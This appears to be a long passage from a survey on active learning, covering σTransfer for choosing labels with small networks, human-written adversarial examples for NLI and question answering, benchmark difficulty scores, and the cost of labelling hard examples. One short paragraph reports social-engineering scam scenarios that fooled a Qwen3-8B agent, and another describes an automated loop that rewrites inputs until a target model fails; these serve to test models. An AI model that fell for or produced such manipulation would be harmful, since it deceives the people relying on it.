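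Fifteen rounds of choosing news articles to label took 4.2 hours with ELECTRA and 2.7 hours with DistilBERT. Scoring the pool of unlabeled articles took more than half of ELECTRA's time. Tsvigun and colleagues found that examples the model was sure about rarely became uncertain later. After the first round, the more uncertain half of the pool contained over 99% of the next round's choices. In most later rounds, they therefore rescored only the most uncertain tenth and a small sample of the rest, which cut DistilBERT's time to 1.5 hours without harming the final model. *ActiveLLM* (2024) notes that the approach still requires a fairly large distilled model and repeated training.

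### Why uncertainty changes with width

Small and large networks may also disagree because of how engineers calculate uncertainty. σTransfer, a method by Bergna and colleagues, corrects this for networks that differ in width (the number of units per layer).

It starts from the Laplace approximation. Training produces one set of weights, but many nearby sets would fit the labelled data almost as well. If those sets give different answers for an unlabelled input, its label can help rule some of them out. The Laplace approximation describes the plausible sets with a bell curve centred on the trained weights. For a single weight, the variance of this curve is

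1 / (c + λ)

Here c is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. The prior precision, λ, limits how much the weight can vary when the data barely constrain it. If the output changes at a rate g as the weight changes, the output's variance is

g² / (c + λ)

For a whole network, this becomes

C = J (H + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ

where J contains the rates for all the weights, H contains the curvatures and I is the identity matrix. A higher λ makes the network look more certain. Engineers usually try many values and keep the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data. For a digit classifier with 4,096 units per layer, trying 61 values took Bergna and colleagues about two hours, compared with 1.5 seconds at width 128.

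The same λ can have a different effect at each width. The last layer of an ordinary network multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If every weight has the same prior variance, a wider layer has more sources of uncertainty. Making the layer 32 times wider then has the same effect as dividing λ by 32, if the activations carry the same information at both widths.

This can change which example the network is most uncertain about. Suppose input A depends strongly on a pattern common in the labelled data (g² = 9, c = 10), and input B depends weakly on a rare one (g² = 1, c = 0.1).

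| Width | Effective λ | Uncertainty about A | Uncertainty about B | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.2 | 9 / 13.2 = 0.68 | 1 / 3.3 = 0.30 | A |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 9 / 10.1 = 0.89 | 1 / 0.2 = 5.00 | B |

Both networks have learned the same patterns from the same labels, but they would ask people to label different inputs.

### How σTransfer works

σTransfer keeps a single λ but multiplies the prior variance of each layer's weights by a factor that depends on the width. In a fully connected network with n units in every hidden layer, the factor is n for the weights that receive the input, 1 for those between hidden layers and 1/n for the output weights. In the example, the factor of 1/n makes λ act the same way at both widths. The architecture fixes these factors, so engineers have no new settings to tune.

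The correction works only if narrow and wide networks learn similar patterns. Bergna and colleagues therefore train them with the maximal update parametrization (μP), which adjusts each layer's starting weights, multipliers and learning rate so that training proceeds similarly at every width. Earlier researchers had used μP to choose the learning rate for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters by testing learning rates on one with 40 million.

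**The guarantee** has four steps. They concern the prior kernel,

K(x, x′) = J(x) S J(x′)ᵀ

where S contains the layer factors. The kernel measures how much the outputs for two inputs vary together before the labels constrain the weights.

1. As the width grows, the kernel approaches a fixed limit. Bergna and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of fixed depth after a fixed number of training steps, under some technical conditions.
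2. The networks' uncertainty then approaches a limit too, because the layer factors affect it only through the kernel.
3. The best value of λ also settles down, if the limit has a single best value.
4. Any score calculated continuously from the predictions and their uncertainty approaches a limit, so sufficiently wide networks choose the same example, unless the top candidates are tied in the limit.

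For two particular networks, let ε be the largest difference between their scores for any candidate. If the large network used the small one's choice, the score it gave that choice would be at most 2ε below its best score. To see why, let a be the small network's choice and b the large network's, and write s and t for the small and large networks' scores. Then

t(b) − t(a) = [t(b) − s(b)] + [s(b) − s(a)] + [s(a) − t(a)] ≤ ε + 0 + ε

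The middle term can't be positive, because a has the small network's highest score. If the two networks' scores for each option differ by at most 0.02, for example, the large network's score for a is at most 0.04 below its highest score. If the large network's highest-scoring option leads by more than 0.04, it also has the small network's highest score.

This bound holds for any two models. The theory shows that ε shrinks as both networks get wider, but it doesn't give the width the small one needs. The guarantee also covers scores, not accuracy, so two networks could agree perfectly on which examples to choose even if those examples aren't worth labelling.

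### Experiments with σTransfer

**Digits.** Bergna and colleagues used a network of width 128 to choose MNIST digits for one of width 4,096. They started with 20 labels and added 20 per round until they had 1,000. The networks scored images by how much labeling them should reduce uncertainty about a separate set of inputs. The table shows the wide network's final accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

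| Set-up | Average rank correlation | Random labels | Narrow network's choices | Wide network's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.07 | 90.1% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| μP only | 0.38 | 89.0% | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| σTransfer (μP and layer factors) | 0.75 | 88.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |

With σTransfer, the wide network kept 3.5 points of a possible 3.8-point gain (92%). Both parts of the method mattered, since using the layer factors without μP gave a correlation of only 0.24.

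The rankings of the narrow and wide standard networks were almost unrelated, but surprisingly, the narrow network's choices produced a better wide network than the wide network's own. That wide network ended only 0.3 points behind the one trained with σTransfer. The advantage of σTransfer was clearer over the whole run, where its narrow network's choices beat random selection by an average of 1.8 points, while the standard narrow network's choices were about 1.1 points worse than random.

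The correlation of 0.07 also comes from a demanding test of the standard set-up, because both networks used λ = 1 without tuning. In another test, Bergna and colleagues tuned λ on the narrow network and ranked one fixed pool of digits. The correlation was 0.67 for standard networks and 0.85 with σTransfer. Even at 0.67, the standard networks typically shared only about two of their top ten images.

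This experiment didn't measure a saving in time, because the researchers retrained the wide network every round, whichever network chose the examples to label. They also simplified the Laplace calculation by ignoring how uncertainty in one weight relates to uncertainty in another. The guarantee covers that simplification only under an extra condition, which they didn't test directly.

On Fashion-MNIST, the two networks' rankings of images to label correlated at 0.73 with σTransfer, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for the alternatives. But averaged over the run, the narrow network's choices were 1.1 points worse than random selection with σTransfer and 4.7 points worse with standard networks. Bergna and colleagues attribute the loss to the early rounds, when the networks had very few labels. They claim that choices transfer on both datasets but that choosing images this way helps only on MNIST.

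**News articles.** Bergna and colleagues trained small language models of several widths on a billion tokens of text, then fitted a simple classifier to each for AG News. Starting with 5,000 labelled articles, the models chose 250 more to label. The model of width 2,048 was 0.14 points less accurate with the articles chosen by a model of width 128 than with those it chose itself. Choosing took 65 seconds with the smaller model and 188 with the larger one, not counting the time to train the models or run the articles through them.

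The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the choices were good. The researchers added only 5% more labels, so even poor choices might have changed little. They chose the 250 articles from a pool of just 512, and two random selections of that size would share about 122. They compared the small model's choices with the large model's own, not with random ones, so the result shows a saving in computing but not in labels. They also tried starting with 50 and 500 labels and using three other widths for the small model. In 9 of the 12 combinations, σTransfer came closest to the loss the large model reached with its own choices.

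**Unfamiliar prompts.** Some decisions transfer less well between the same language models. Bergna and colleagues used the model of width 128 to decide when the one of width 2,048 should decline to answer. With σTransfer, the small model's uncertainty flagged 88% of prompts from unfamiliar datasets, compared with 98% for the large model's own. The figures were 86% and 97% with the standard set-up, so correcting for width made little difference here.

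### How different the two networks can be

The guarantee behind σTransfer covers networks that differ only in width. Bergna and colleagues haven't proved that the kernel converges for their language models, and they leave networks that grow in both width and depth to future work. They tested such a pair, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, but not on choosing labels. With σTransfer, using the small model's best λ for the large one caused almost no increase in loss. But when they selected λ by a more refined criterion on eight of the ten tasks, the standard set-up transferred it equally well. With either set-up, using the small model to select which prompts the large one should decline caught an average of 96% of unfamiliar prompts.

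A large difference in size can also be a problem when engineers use a small model to choose training data for a large one without buying new labels. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models were generally a good guide to large ones, even when the large model needed 175 times as much computing, but in some settings a much smaller model was not. They conclude that small models are effective for choosing datasets as long as the difference in scale is not too large.

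No general rule exists for finding that limit in advance. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that few researchers have systematically studied when conclusions from small models hold for large ones. It compares the problem to tuning training settings, where the settings chosen on a small model are often poor for a larger one.

For networks that differ only in width, a team could run a check with little compute by ranking the same pool with two small networks, such as ones of width 128 and 256. If their top choices differ a lot, the large network's will probably differ from theirs too. If they agree, the team still has to compare the choices with random ones, because the networks on Fashion-MNIST would probably have passed this check.

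## Examples that people write to fool a model

In active learning, a model picks hard examples from an existing pool. People can also write new ones while a model answers each attempt, so that they see what fools it. This suits text better than images. To build ImageNet-A, for example, researchers had to search for photographs that fooled a network. Researchers call the written examples "adversarial", but they are new hard examples rather than perturbed versions of existing inputs.

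The procedure usually has five steps:

1. A writer reads a passage and writes a question or statement about it, with the correct answer.
2. The model answers at once, and the writer sees the result.
3. If the model is right, the writer may try again, up to a limit.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check the writer's answer. The writer gets a bonus if they confirm it.
5. Engineers may retrain the model on the new examples and start another round.

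Without step 4, writers could earn bonuses with wrong or ambiguous answers.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this procedure for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged ones. A writer claimed that melee weapons were good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly accepted this.

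Writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two, with RoBERTa retrained each time on examples from the earlier rounds. In those two rounds, each attempt was tested on one of several copies of RoBERTa, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The rounds produced about 17,000, 45,000 and 100,000 training examples, including attempts that failed to fool the model. All 3,200 test examples were confirmed model errors. The table shows accuracy on these test examples, where guessing would give 33%.

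| Model and training data | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, ordinary data and all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data and all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The failures transferred in both directions. RoBERTa got more than half of the first round, which was written against BERT, wrong, compared with 7% of the statements in an ordinary test set. BERT did worse than guessing on examples written against RoBERTa. But some of the examples' difficulty was specific to the model they were written to fool. After training on all the data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points in the first round but by less than one point in the two rounds written against RoBERTa.

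Training on the new examples helped, perhaps not only by teaching inference. A RoBERTa model given the statements without the passages still reached 46.3% and 42.8% accuracy in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the tests are. It could also mean that the models mostly learned how annotators phrase true and false statements. They must have learned some inference too, because training on Adversarial NLI alone gave about 86% accuracy on MNLI, an ordinary dataset.

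### Questions written against weak and strong models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) compared questions written to fool three increasingly strong models: BiDAF (an older network without a pretrained transformer), BERT and RoBERTa. Annotators wrote questions whose answer was a phrase in a passage, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model got wrong. They scored each of the model's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer. If the right answer is "New York" and the model gives "New York City", F1 is 80. They counted an answer as correct if it scored above 40.

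The next table gives F1 for new copies of each model, trained on SQuAD, a large set of ordinary questions.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions written to fool the weakest model were still moderately hard for the strongest, RoBERTa, which scored 22 points lower on them than on ordinary questions. Questions written to fool RoBERTa were about as hard for BERT as for a newly trained copy of RoBERTa. The new copy answered 16% of them exactly right, while the original copy had answered none, so a small part of their difficulty depended on the random initialization. People also scored lower on questions written to fool stronger models.

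To find out whether such questions are useful for training, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind.

| Training questions | Ordinary test | Test against BiDAF | Test against BERT | Test against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

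On the hardest test, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on ordinary questions, 39.9 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. The BiDAF questions therefore gave (39.9 − 22.1) / (41.0 − 22.1), or 94%, of the gain from the RoBERTa questions, even though BiDAF is a much weaker model. They also did less harm to accuracy on ordinary questions. The harm disappeared when the researchers added the new questions to all of SQuAD.

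After training on 10,000 questions written to fool it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on similar questions, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary ones. Examples can apparently be too hard for a weak model to learn from but still useful for training a stronger one.

### A randomised comparison

The ordinary questions in *Beat the AI* came from an earlier project with different annotators. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this difference by randomly assigning workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages and wrote five questions about each.

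The table shows RoBERTa's average F1 after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The adversarial tests are the three from *Beat the AI*, and the others are 12 established question-answering datasets.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Random sample of questions written against BERT | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Questions written without an opponent | 36.8 | 57.5 |

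Training on questions that people wrote to fool a model improved results on tests made the same way, but usually hurt them elsewhere. On 11 of the 12 other datasets, models trained on ordinary questions did better than models trained on questions that fooled BERT. The exception was DROP, whose question writers had also tried to fool a model.

The middle row covers all questions from writers who were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. These worked better than the successful questions alone, so discarding the failed attempts made the training set worse. Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to 23,100 existing questions. On the 12 datasets, the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's average from 59.1 to 55.8, while the ordinary ones raised it to 61.4.

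One reason may be that writers avoid the kinds of questions the model answers well. The questions that fooled BERT included far fewer about dates and more that needed numerical reasoning, so a model trained only on them would get too few questions of common kinds. Active learning has a similar sampling bias, but there researchers can correct it by weighting each example according to how likely it was to be selected. They can't calculate that likelihood here, because people write the questions rather than select them from a pool.

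### Twenty rounds

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of data collection was not enough. To afford 20 rounds, they used only ten paragraphs. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Separate groups of workers wrote statements without a model, to fool a fixed RoBERTa, or to fool a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. The test set had about 1,000 statements that experts wrote about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model.

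Training on ordinary examples gave the most accurate model through the first four rounds, but its accuracy soon levelled off. By round 20, training on examples written to fool the updated model gave the best accuracy, 84.4%, compared with an average of 93.2% for people. That model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. The examples written to fool the updated model were also longer and more varied, and contained fewer phrases that gave away the answer.

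The advantage carried over to ALBERT, which was not used to collect the examples. ALBERT reached 83.1% with the ordinary examples, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the updated one. The 2.7-point gain from ordinary examples to those written against the updated model was about half of RoBERTa's, so some of the benefit was probably specific to the model people were trying to fool.

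### Rounds, test sets and the disagreement between studies

The number of rounds explains part of the conflict. Kaushik's experiment had one round, and in Wallace and colleagues' experiment ordinary examples also worked better at first. Early on, writers concentrate on a few of the model's weaknesses, so their examples may leave out much of the task. Once training has corrected those weaknesses, writers have to find new ones, and the collection gradually covers more of the task.

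The choice of test set matters at least as much. Wallace's gains were on new statements about the ten paragraphs used in training. On two outside datasets, models from all three kinds of training were about as accurate as the original model. After twenty rounds, then, there was no sign of the disadvantage that Kaushik found on other datasets, whether because of the extra rounds or for some other reason, but there was no advantage either.

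One later result doesn't fit this explanation. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 questions with an opponent and 2,000 without, in a single round. An ELECTRA model scored 58.8 after training on the first set and 52.0 after training on the second, on the same family of outside datasets that Kaushik used. The opponent was very strong, and fewer than 2% of the questions written against it were confirmed to have fooled it, so the training set was much closer to Kaushik's random sample than to the set of successful questions. That may be why it did no harm, but it doesn't explain a gain of almost seven points. The result is also less certain to hold for larger projects because the training sets were small.

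### Time, pay and rejected work

When the model is stronger, writers fail to fool it more often, so each confirmed error costs more. The figures below come from different tasks and cover 2019 to 2021.

| Study and opponent | Attempts that fooled it | Writing time | Failed checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, BERT | 30% | 125 seconds per confirmed error (median) | 38% of apparent errors |
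| Nie and colleagues, RoBERTa in round 3 | 17% | 157 seconds per confirmed error (median) | 51% of apparent errors |
| *Beat the AI*, BiDAF | 59% | 9 minutes for up to five questions (mean) | 12% of questions |
| *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa | 44% | 11 minutes for up to five questions (mean) | 17% of questions |
| *Models in the Loop*, ELECTRA | 1.9%, after checking | 81 minutes per confirmed error | – |

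The rejection rates depend on how strict the checks were. In Adversarial NLI, at least two people had to confirm the writer's label, while in *Beat the AI* one matching answer out of three was enough. The rate in Adversarial NLI also rose because the model improved. Apparent errors that failed checking made up 9 to 11% of all attempts in every round, but confirmed errors fell from 18% to 9%. As real errors become rarer, a larger share of the examples that seem to fool a model are flawed, so checking becomes more important.

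Wallace and colleagues had people check every example, and rejected 30% of those written without a model and 37% of those written against the updated model. They estimate that an example written against a model costs about twice as much as one written without. They consider examples written against a model better value over many rounds, but didn't test what 40 rounds of writing without a model would have achieved for the same money.

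Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for five questions, or about $15 an hour, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The whole study cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions. *Beat the AI* paid $2 for up to five successful questions. It spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each, including training and checking. At $15 an hour, finding one confirmed error in the strong ELECTRA model, which took 81 minutes, would cost about $20.

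The 2021 study by Bartolo and colleagues also tested whether a second model could speed up the writing by suggesting questions that annotators could accept, edit or ignore. When annotators weren't trying to fool a model but saw suggested questions that the ELECTRA model got wrong, the time per confirmed error fell to 29 minutes. But training on those questions gave a score of only 54.3 on the outside datasets, so finding errors faster didn't produce equally good training data. Some other combinations of suggestions and models to fool did better than writing against a model without suggestions.

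### Whether old sets are still hard

Models quickly came close to human scores on the questions written to fool BiDAF, the weakest model used in *Beat the AI*. By 2021, an ELECTRA model trained partly on the *Beat the AI* data scored 77.6 on those questions, compared with 78.5 for people. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, it scored 63.2, about ten points below people.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a way to track this over time. They first estimate the probability that someone with skill β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly:

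p = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here σ converts any number to a probability, and γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) · (1 + κ)

where μ is skilled people's probability of a correct answer minus skilled models' probability. Disagreement among expert people, δ, lowers the score because it suggests that the question is ambiguous. The last term, κ, rewards questions that distinguish well between levels of skill. A positive score means that the question is still easier for people than for models.

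The tests covered models released from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions that people wrote to fool a model, had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply to 0.13. FM2, a set of claims that people wrote in a fact-checking game, has been easier for models than for people since 2022.

Sung and colleagues then held a contest for trivia experts and kept 182 of the 399 questions they wrote. The new set, AdvQA, had μ = 0.17, δ = 0.08 and κ = 0.93, for a score of about 0.3. The writers had seen answers only from small models such as DistilBERT, but their questions still fooled much larger ones. For example, GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. The newest models tested were from 2024, so the set is probably easier for current ones.

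DROP stayed hard for longer than one might expect of questions that people wrote to fool BiDAF. o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, still scored only 84.3 on a sample of them, compared with 96.4 for people. The questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic, which may have kept them hard whether or not they fooled BiDAF.

### Language models as writers

Large language models can write candidate examples for much less than people charge. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and CondaQA, a dataset about negation. After they improved the instructions several times, 89% of its DROP questions and 73% of its CondaQA questions were valid. But its DROP questions were much easier than the human-written ones. Five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on them. For example, o3-mini scored 74.3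 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on GPT-4 Turbo's.

Part of this gap may come from extra filtering, because Gill and colleagues kept a machine-written question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer. They also didn't ask GPT-4 Turbo to write against an opponent, so the result doesn't show how well a language model could do with the feedback that human writers get.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) also found that people wrote more effective scam scenarios than language models did, when the target was an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The human scenarios succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best machine-written ones, by GPT-5.4. Giving the scammer more information or removing ways to verify a claim made the human scenarios more effective, but not the machine-written ones. Because the target was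 a small model, the success rates are weak evidence about stronger agents.

Other systems give the language model feedback. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one model explains why the target answered as it did, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The loop repeats after each failure, so one example can take many model calls. People would still have to check the labels before relying on them for training.

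## What labels for hard examples cost and what they are worth

Most active learning experiments measure savings in labels rather than money. Using fewer labels may not save money, because people may take longer to label hard examples, may disagree about them, or may label some that the model can't learn from. If a method needs 40% fewer labels but each one costs twice as much, labeling costs 20% more in total.

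### The break-even condition

Choosing which examples to label saves money only if

n_chosen × c_chosen + K < n_random × c_random

Here n is the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, c is the average cost of one label, and K is the cost of the computing used to choose examples.

Suppose a model needs labels for 10,000 random examples at 10 cents each, which costs $1,000. With chosen examples it needs only 6,000 labels, but these examples are harder and cost 15 cents each to label, and choosing them takes $200 of computing. The total is 6,000 × $0.15 + $200 = $1,100, which is $100 more than labeling random examples, even though 40% fewer labels are needed.

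Rearranging the condition gives the highest price that a team can afford to pay for a hard label:

c_chosen / c_random < (1 − K/B) / S

B is the bill for random labels and S is the speed-up factor, here 0.6. The limit is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, so choosing which examples to label saves money only if a hard label costs less than 13.3 cents. The next table varies the invented figures.

| Situation | Chosen labels | Cost per label | Computing | Total | Random bill |
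|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6,000 | $0.15 | $200 | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| Hard labels cost no more than others | 6,000 | $0.10 | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Small acquisition model, equally good choices | 6,000 | $0.15 | $10 | $910 | $1,000 |
| Small acquisition model, slightly worse choices | 6,500 | $0.15 | $10 | $985 | $1,000 |
| Expert labels, ten times the price | 6,000 | $1.50 | $200 | $9,200 | $10,000 |

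Using a small acquisition model to choose the examples turns the loss into a saving, but most of that saving disappears if the small model's choices are slightly worse. When labels are expensive, the cost of computing hardly matters, and the net saving depends on how much harder the chosen examples are to label.

### Time and disagreement

Simulated experiments treat every example as equally quick to label. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) criticises this because examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) makes the same criticism and suggests that the time people actually spend labelling is probably the best measure of cost.

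In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) timed 20 people as they labeled about 10,500 photographs of animals from 15 easily confused classes. The researchers then simulated active learning, starting with 100 random images and adding 100 per round. Uncertainty selection gave higher accuracy than random selection for the same number of labels, but the images it chose had taken people almost a second longer to label on average.

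In the original example, hard labels can cost at most a third more before the saving disappears, so an extra second per label would remove it only if an ordinary label took less than three seconds. Annotators in this project set sliders to show how likely each class was, which probably took longer than three seconds. But Herde and colleagues trained the classifier on the correct labels instead of the annotators' labels, so their comparison leaves out any extra mistakes people make on uncertain images.

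The annotators were right only about 67% of the time. The usual remedy is to collect several labels for each image and take the majority.

| Labels per image | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 67.1% |
| 3 on average | 73.7% |
| 5 | 80.7% |

The second label doubled the cost and brought no improvement. If each label is right with probability p, and a coin toss settles every disagreement, the chance of a correct result from two labels is

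p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

This is the same as for one label. Even five labels left almost a fifth of the images wrong.

Random examples may need repeat labels too, so the break-even condition depends on how many more the hard ones need. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Two annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on clear topics and 56 to 69% of the time on contested ones. For a rough estimate, suppose a team buys two labels for every comment and a third when the first two differ. A clear comment then needs about 2.1 labels and a contested one 2.3 to 2.4, so the contested comment costs 10 to 16% more.

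That alone wouldn't cancel a 40% saving, but the extra label doesn't make the labels on contested comments as reliable as those on clear ones. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the first annotators had been unanimous.

Better statistics can replace some of the repeat labels. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty from how annotators agree, without knowing the right answers. Its simplest model uses Sung and colleagues' formula for quiz questions with γ set to 1, so the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. An annotator of ability 1 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty −1, but 50% on one of difficulty 1. An annotator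 of ability 3 is right 88% of the time on the harder item, so that person's vote should count for more. On six datasets, these models inferred the correct labels more consistently than most alternatives, though they weren't always the best.

Herde and colleagues found that training needs far fewer labels when the method learns how reliable each annotator is while it trains the classifier. One such method reached 79.3% accuracy with a single label per image, while ordinary training on the majority vote of five labels reached 80.3%. A team that buys five labels for every hard image may therefore be paying for information it could mostly get from one.

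### Labels that the model cannot use

A correct label is still wasted if the model can't learn from it. Karamcheti and colleagues measured how common such examples are in datasets of questions about images. They trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to the right answer to each question. For 25 to 30% of the questions, this probability was low on average and varied little during training, meaning that the model never came close to the answer.

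Active learning methods selected many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only when the harder ones began to run out. Random selection chose them in proportion to their share of the pool. Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the half of the pool with the lowest product of the two numbers. Active learning was two to three times as efficient as random selection on the remaining questions. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth.

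Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of the unlearnable questions from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some required abilities the model lacked, such as reasoning in several steps. Others had no single right answer, such as what is on a shelf that holds several objects. Labels for questions with no single right answer are probably useless to any model, but a stronger successor could learn from the rest, even though the model that chose them could not.

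A team needs the labels to calculate both numbers, so it can't use this filter to avoid paying for bad examples and can only budget for them. If a quarter of the chosen examples in the original calculation didn't improve the model, the team would need to buy 8,000 labels to get 6,000 useful ones, and the total cost would rise from $1,100 to $1,400. Random selection would also waste some labels, but fewer.

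Mislabelled examples also tend to be among the hardest, because a good model's prediction will usually differ from a wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, looked for mislabelled examples in preference data, which developers use to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. Gao and colleagues judged two of the three hardest examples in one dataset to be mislabelled. But reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't eliminate the harm from training on them.

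This shows that most of the hard labels were right, but many could still have been wrong. If a fifth had been wrong, reversing all of them would have made the other four fifths wrong. A more selective test used a separate model to find and correct suspicious labels. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 15.4%, whereas leaving out the harder half of the data raised it to 27.1%. Wrong labels therefore seem to explain little of the harm in this case.

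### When hard examples teach more

Whether a label for a hard example is worth a higher price depends on how much the model has already learned. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for a linear classifier trained on examples labelled by a second, perfectly accurate classifier. Examples closer to the true decision boundary count as harder. The paper compares training on the hardest examples, the easiest examples and a random selection of the same size.

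If the original dataset is large compared with the number of weights, keeping the hardest examples works best. They lie near the classifier's boundary and show exactly where it runs, while most of the others are redundant. If the dataset is small, keeping the hardest examples does worse than random selection and worse than keeping the easiest. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, which the classifier has to learn first. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10.

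The gain from hard examples also depends on how accurately they are identified. If the classifier that ranks the examples has a boundary at an angle of 10° to the true one, there is no benefit to keeping less than 24% of the data, according to the theory, however large the dataset is. At 20°, the limit is 46%. For the evenly spread inputs in this theory, a classifier's error rate is this angle divided by 180°, so the two angles correspond to error rates of only about 6% and 11%. Early in active learning, the acquisition model usually makes more errors than that, which is a reason to be less selective at first. It is also better to be less selective with a small, less accurate acquisition model than with a large one.

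On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues could discard about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the scores they compared for choosing which images to discard require labels, but one they developed doesn't. It groups images by the features of a network trained without labels, and treats an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. It did about as well as the best score that uses labels when they kept at least 70 to 80% of the images.

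This could in principle save a fifth of the labels, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. All the scores tended to discard too many images from some classes, and Sorscher and colleagues corrected this by partly balancing the classes, which requires knowing each image's class. A fifth is also a small saving, because even if computing were free, choosing images would save no money once each chosen label cost 25% more than a random one.

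**Examples beyond a model's ability.** Gao and colleagues tested whether larger models can use harder examples. They ranked about 7,000 preference pairs by the loss of models that hadn't trained on them, and then trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the pairs in order, from easiest to hardest. The model with 3 billion parameters performed best after the easiest 64% of the pairs, the 7-billion model after 71% and the 14-billion model after 81%. Training on the remaining pairs made each model worse.

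They also report that examples that are easy for a small model are mostly easy for larger ones. Some of this overlap would occur even if the rankings were unrelated, because they counted 81% of all the examples as easy for the largest model, so 81% of the small model's easy examples would be too. Better evidence comes from using one model's ranking to train another. A ranking by 3-billion-parameter models helped the 7-billion-parameter model, though slightly less than its own ranking did. A small model can therefore identify data that a larger one will learn from, but because of its own limits, it would exclude some examples that the larger one can use.

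Leaving out hard examples lowered a Mistral model's maths score. After training on the easier half of a larger preference dataset, the model solved 14.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 30.4% after training on all of it. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6%. Hard examples can apparently lower a model's general score and still provide most of what it learns about one skill.

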